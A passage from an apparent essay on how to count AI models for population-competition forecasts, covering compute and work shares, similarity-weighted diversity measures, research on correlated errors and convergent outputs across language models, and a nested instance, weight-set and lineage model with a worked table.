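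Hughes's simulated corals behaved in the same way. The population stopped growing although the model did not include crowding, and its final size depended on how many young corals settled each year. If the number of AI models in use levels off, that alone won't show that they have reached a carrying capacity, because developers may be releasing new models as fast as old ones fall out of use.

### Compute, tokens and work

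Compute is the closest AI equivalent of ground cover. A forecaster who measures it can add large and small models together, and doesn't need to decide whether a conversation that moves between servers is one instance or two. The number of agents in Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on which model the chips run, but the chips' computing power doesn't.

However, the same amount of compute can do very different amounts of work. If the compute in use doubles and better models do three times as much with each unit, the work done grows sixfold. Counting tokens doesn't solve this, because a model that writes 5,000 tokens to reach an answer counts ten times as much as one that reaches the same answer in 500. Compute is a good measure of competition for chips, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI is replacing human workers needs to measure the work done.

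Suppose that humans do an amount of work W₁ and AI does W₂, and that these amounts grow at rates g₁ and g₂. AI's share of the total is p = W₂/(W₁ + W₂), and it changes at the rate

dp/dt = (g₂ − g₁) p (1 − p)

This is a replacement model with no head count. If g₂ exceeds g₁ by 1 per year, an AI share of 10 percent grows to 23 percent after one year, 45 percent after two and 69 percent after three.

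AI's share of output can rise either because humans are losing work or because AI is adding to it. If human output rises from 90 units to 99 while AI output rises from 10 to 198, AI's share goes from 10 to 67 percent, even though humans are doing more than before. The share also depends on how one values different work. Suppose a company's staff answer 400 customer requests at $5 each, and its AI answers 600 at 50 cents each. AI then accounts for 60 percent of the requests but 13 percent of the spending.

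### The effective number of types

Resource measures ignore how many kinds of AI there are. A count of kinds has the opposite fault, because it gives a model with a dozen users the same weight as one with a hundred million. The effective number of types takes account of their shares:

D = 1/Σp²

Here p is the share of each type, and Σ means adding up over all types. If three models have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, Σp² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and D is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Σp² is the probability that two randomly chosen units of work come from the same model. With k equally common models that probability is 1/k, so its reciprocal, D, is the number of equally common models that would be just as diverse.

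In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost argues that ecologists should convert diversity indices into effective numbers, which behave as people expect a measure of diversity to. For example, when the number of equally common species doubles from ten to twenty, the widely used index 1 − Σp² rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the effective number rises from 10 to 20.

D belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. Another measure in the family, the exponential of Shannon entropy, gives rare types more weight than D does and equals 2.8 for the same three models.

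Both versions treat any two types as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, add a similarity z for each pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The formula becomes

D = 1/ΣΣ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where i and j run over all the types. Suppose that every pair among the three models has a similarity of 0.8. Two random units of work come from the same model with probability 0.38 and from different models with probability 0.62, so the sum is 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.876. D is then about 1.14, barely more than one model. Similarity can only lower the effective number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the measure to places in AI output, gets this relationship backwards.

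This version largely avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. If the model with a 50 percent share comes in two compressed versions with 25 percent each, the plain effective number rises from 2.6 to 3.9. If the similarity is 1 between those two versions and 0 between all other pairs, the new formula still gives 2.6.

Choosing z is difficult. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that choosing the similarity z of two species amounts to choosing the effective number of a community with equal shares of both. That number is 2/(1 + z), so setting z at 0.8 means counting two equally popular models as 1.11 models. The book adds that ignoring similarity is also a choice, because it sets z at 0 for every pair of different species.

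*Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a formula for converting distance to similarity, z = e^(−ud), where z is the similarity, d is the distance and u is a scale that the researcher picks. If all three models are a distance of 1 apart, a u of 0.22 gives a similarity of about 0.8 and an effective number of 1.14, while a u of 1 gives 0.37 and 1.64.

### How similar are different models?

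Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. In an analysis of 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about 8 different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

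These scores partly reflect a shared topic, language and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a baseline but abandoned them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

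A measured similarity of 0.8 therefore shouldn't go straight into Leinster and Cobbold's formula. If answers with different ideas score 0.7, a researcher might rescale the measurements so that 0.7 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A score of 0.8 then becomes 0.33, and the effective number of the three models rises from 1.14 to 1.70.

The similarity of models' answers also depends on the request. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of them used a river. Across twelve topics, instructions to avoid clichés or the obvious choice cut the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

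Models' mistakes are better evidence of shared failures than metaphors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

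Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. By this measure, the 20 firms were equivalent to between five and six independent firms, which would also leave out about 20 percent. Shared error accounts for only part of the overlap in rejections, since some applicants probably suited the job badly and some firms may have drawn the same model.

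More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, but weaker models on the panel may have contributed.

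Such data can help a forecaster judge how much safety comes from having many models, but they can't show how many AIs there are. Two models that give identical answers still use separate chips and may have different owners, and withdrawing one leaves the other running. They may also compete harder than two dissimilar models, because customers can easily replace one with the other. An effective number of 1.14 would be useless for predicting electricity demand, and it wouldn't mean that the models competed little with each other.

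### The case for several counts

Jones and colleagues draw on software and social epistemology, the study of how people and groups gain knowledge from one another, for their four levels of analysis. In both areas, "how many?" can have more than one correct answer. A company may have written one word processor and sold a million copies, and a jury of twelve people delivers one verdict. Beckmann and Butlin summarise the proposal as saying that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Jones and colleagues expect this to affect research, AI ethics and everyday talk about AI.

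For population models, the argument for pluralism (using several counts) can be put in four steps:

1. A unit suits a question if it has the properties that the question is about.
2. Questions about AI populations concern different properties, such as using electricity, sharing a flaw or keeping control of an account.
3. No AI unit has all of these properties.
4. A researcher who asks several of these questions therefore needs several counts.

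Population models can count AIs differently for different purposes even if there is one true number of AI minds. An electricity company, for example, would still need a different figure. Someone might object that the number of minds, if there are any, seems to be a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Beckmann and Butlin think it possible that even the question of how many minds there are has no single correct answer, and that language models host minds of several kinds.

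Researchers already take the second step. *The Pando Problem* notes that people in AI safety usually treat everything that runs on one set of weights as one individual, because they ask questions such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

The third step is true of current systems but might not stay true. If robots each carried their own chips, learned from experience by changing their own weights and were never copied, every robot would be one instance, one deployment and one weight set. A head count would then work about as well as it does for people.

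Keeping several counts also carries a risk, because someone with four counts can quote whichever is most alarming or most reassuring. The counts are useful together only if modelers specify how they are connected. Clarke's plant demographers faced a similar problem, since they made errors when they counted only genets or only ramets.

### A nested model

An obvious objection to pluralism is that the competition equations have room for only one N₂. A nested model meets this objection by keeping track of instances within weight sets and weight sets within lineages, then calculating the single number that the human equation needs:

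dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + Σ aⱼnⱼ) / K₁]

Here nⱼ is the number of instances of weight set j, and aⱼ is the effect of one such instance on the human population. The sum replaces α₁₂N₂ and, unlike rescaling from one unit to another, doesn't require every weight set to have the same number of instances.

In this example, the chips can run 100,000 instances. A is a base model, B is a fine-tune of A, and C is a base model from a separate pretraining run. The figures for A to D are in thousands of instances, and the last column counts only lineages that start from a base model and still have instances running.

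| What happens | A | B | C | D | All instances | Weight sets in use | Lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Demand for B and C rises by half, and all three share the full chips in proportion to demand | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| A developer fine-tunes B to make D, which takes some of B's users | 50 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| A flaw found only in A forces its withdrawal | 0 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
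| A flaw that B and D both inherited from A forces their withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

Users affect the number of instances, developers add weight sets, and an inherited flaw can remove most of a lineage at once. Because these events happen at different levels, no single column records them all. For example, the number of instances doesn't change in the first two events, although B and C gain on A and a new weight set appears.

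The human equation can reflect changes that the total does not show. If one instance of A slows human growth as much as 0.5 workers would, and one instance of any other model as much as 0.2 workers would, the sum starts at 38,000 workers. It falls to 35,000 when B and C gain on A, and to 10,000 when A is withdrawn.

Effective numbers can be calculated at the same levels. *How to partition diversity* (2014) develops measures, including similarity-weighted ones, that split diversity into parts within and between groups. Under the Shannon entropy version, ignoring similarity, the four weight sets in the third row have an effective number of about 3.35, the product of 1.75 effective lineages and an average of 1.91 effective weight sets in each. Most of the variety would disappear if the larger lineage failed.

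A nested model needs more data than a single count does, including the number of instances of each weight set, which outsiders usually can't see for closed models. Merges also break the nesting, because a merged weight set has more than one parent. If someone merged B and C, the model would have to record both as parents so that a flaw in either lineage could reach the merged weight set. It would still have to count the merged set's instances only once.

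A deployment doesn't always stay within one weight set either, since an owner can move an agent from A to C and keep its memory. The simplest solution is to label each instance with both its weight set and its deployment. A forecaster could then count the same instances by weight set to study the effects of a flaw, or by deployment to study the effects of an owner's decision.
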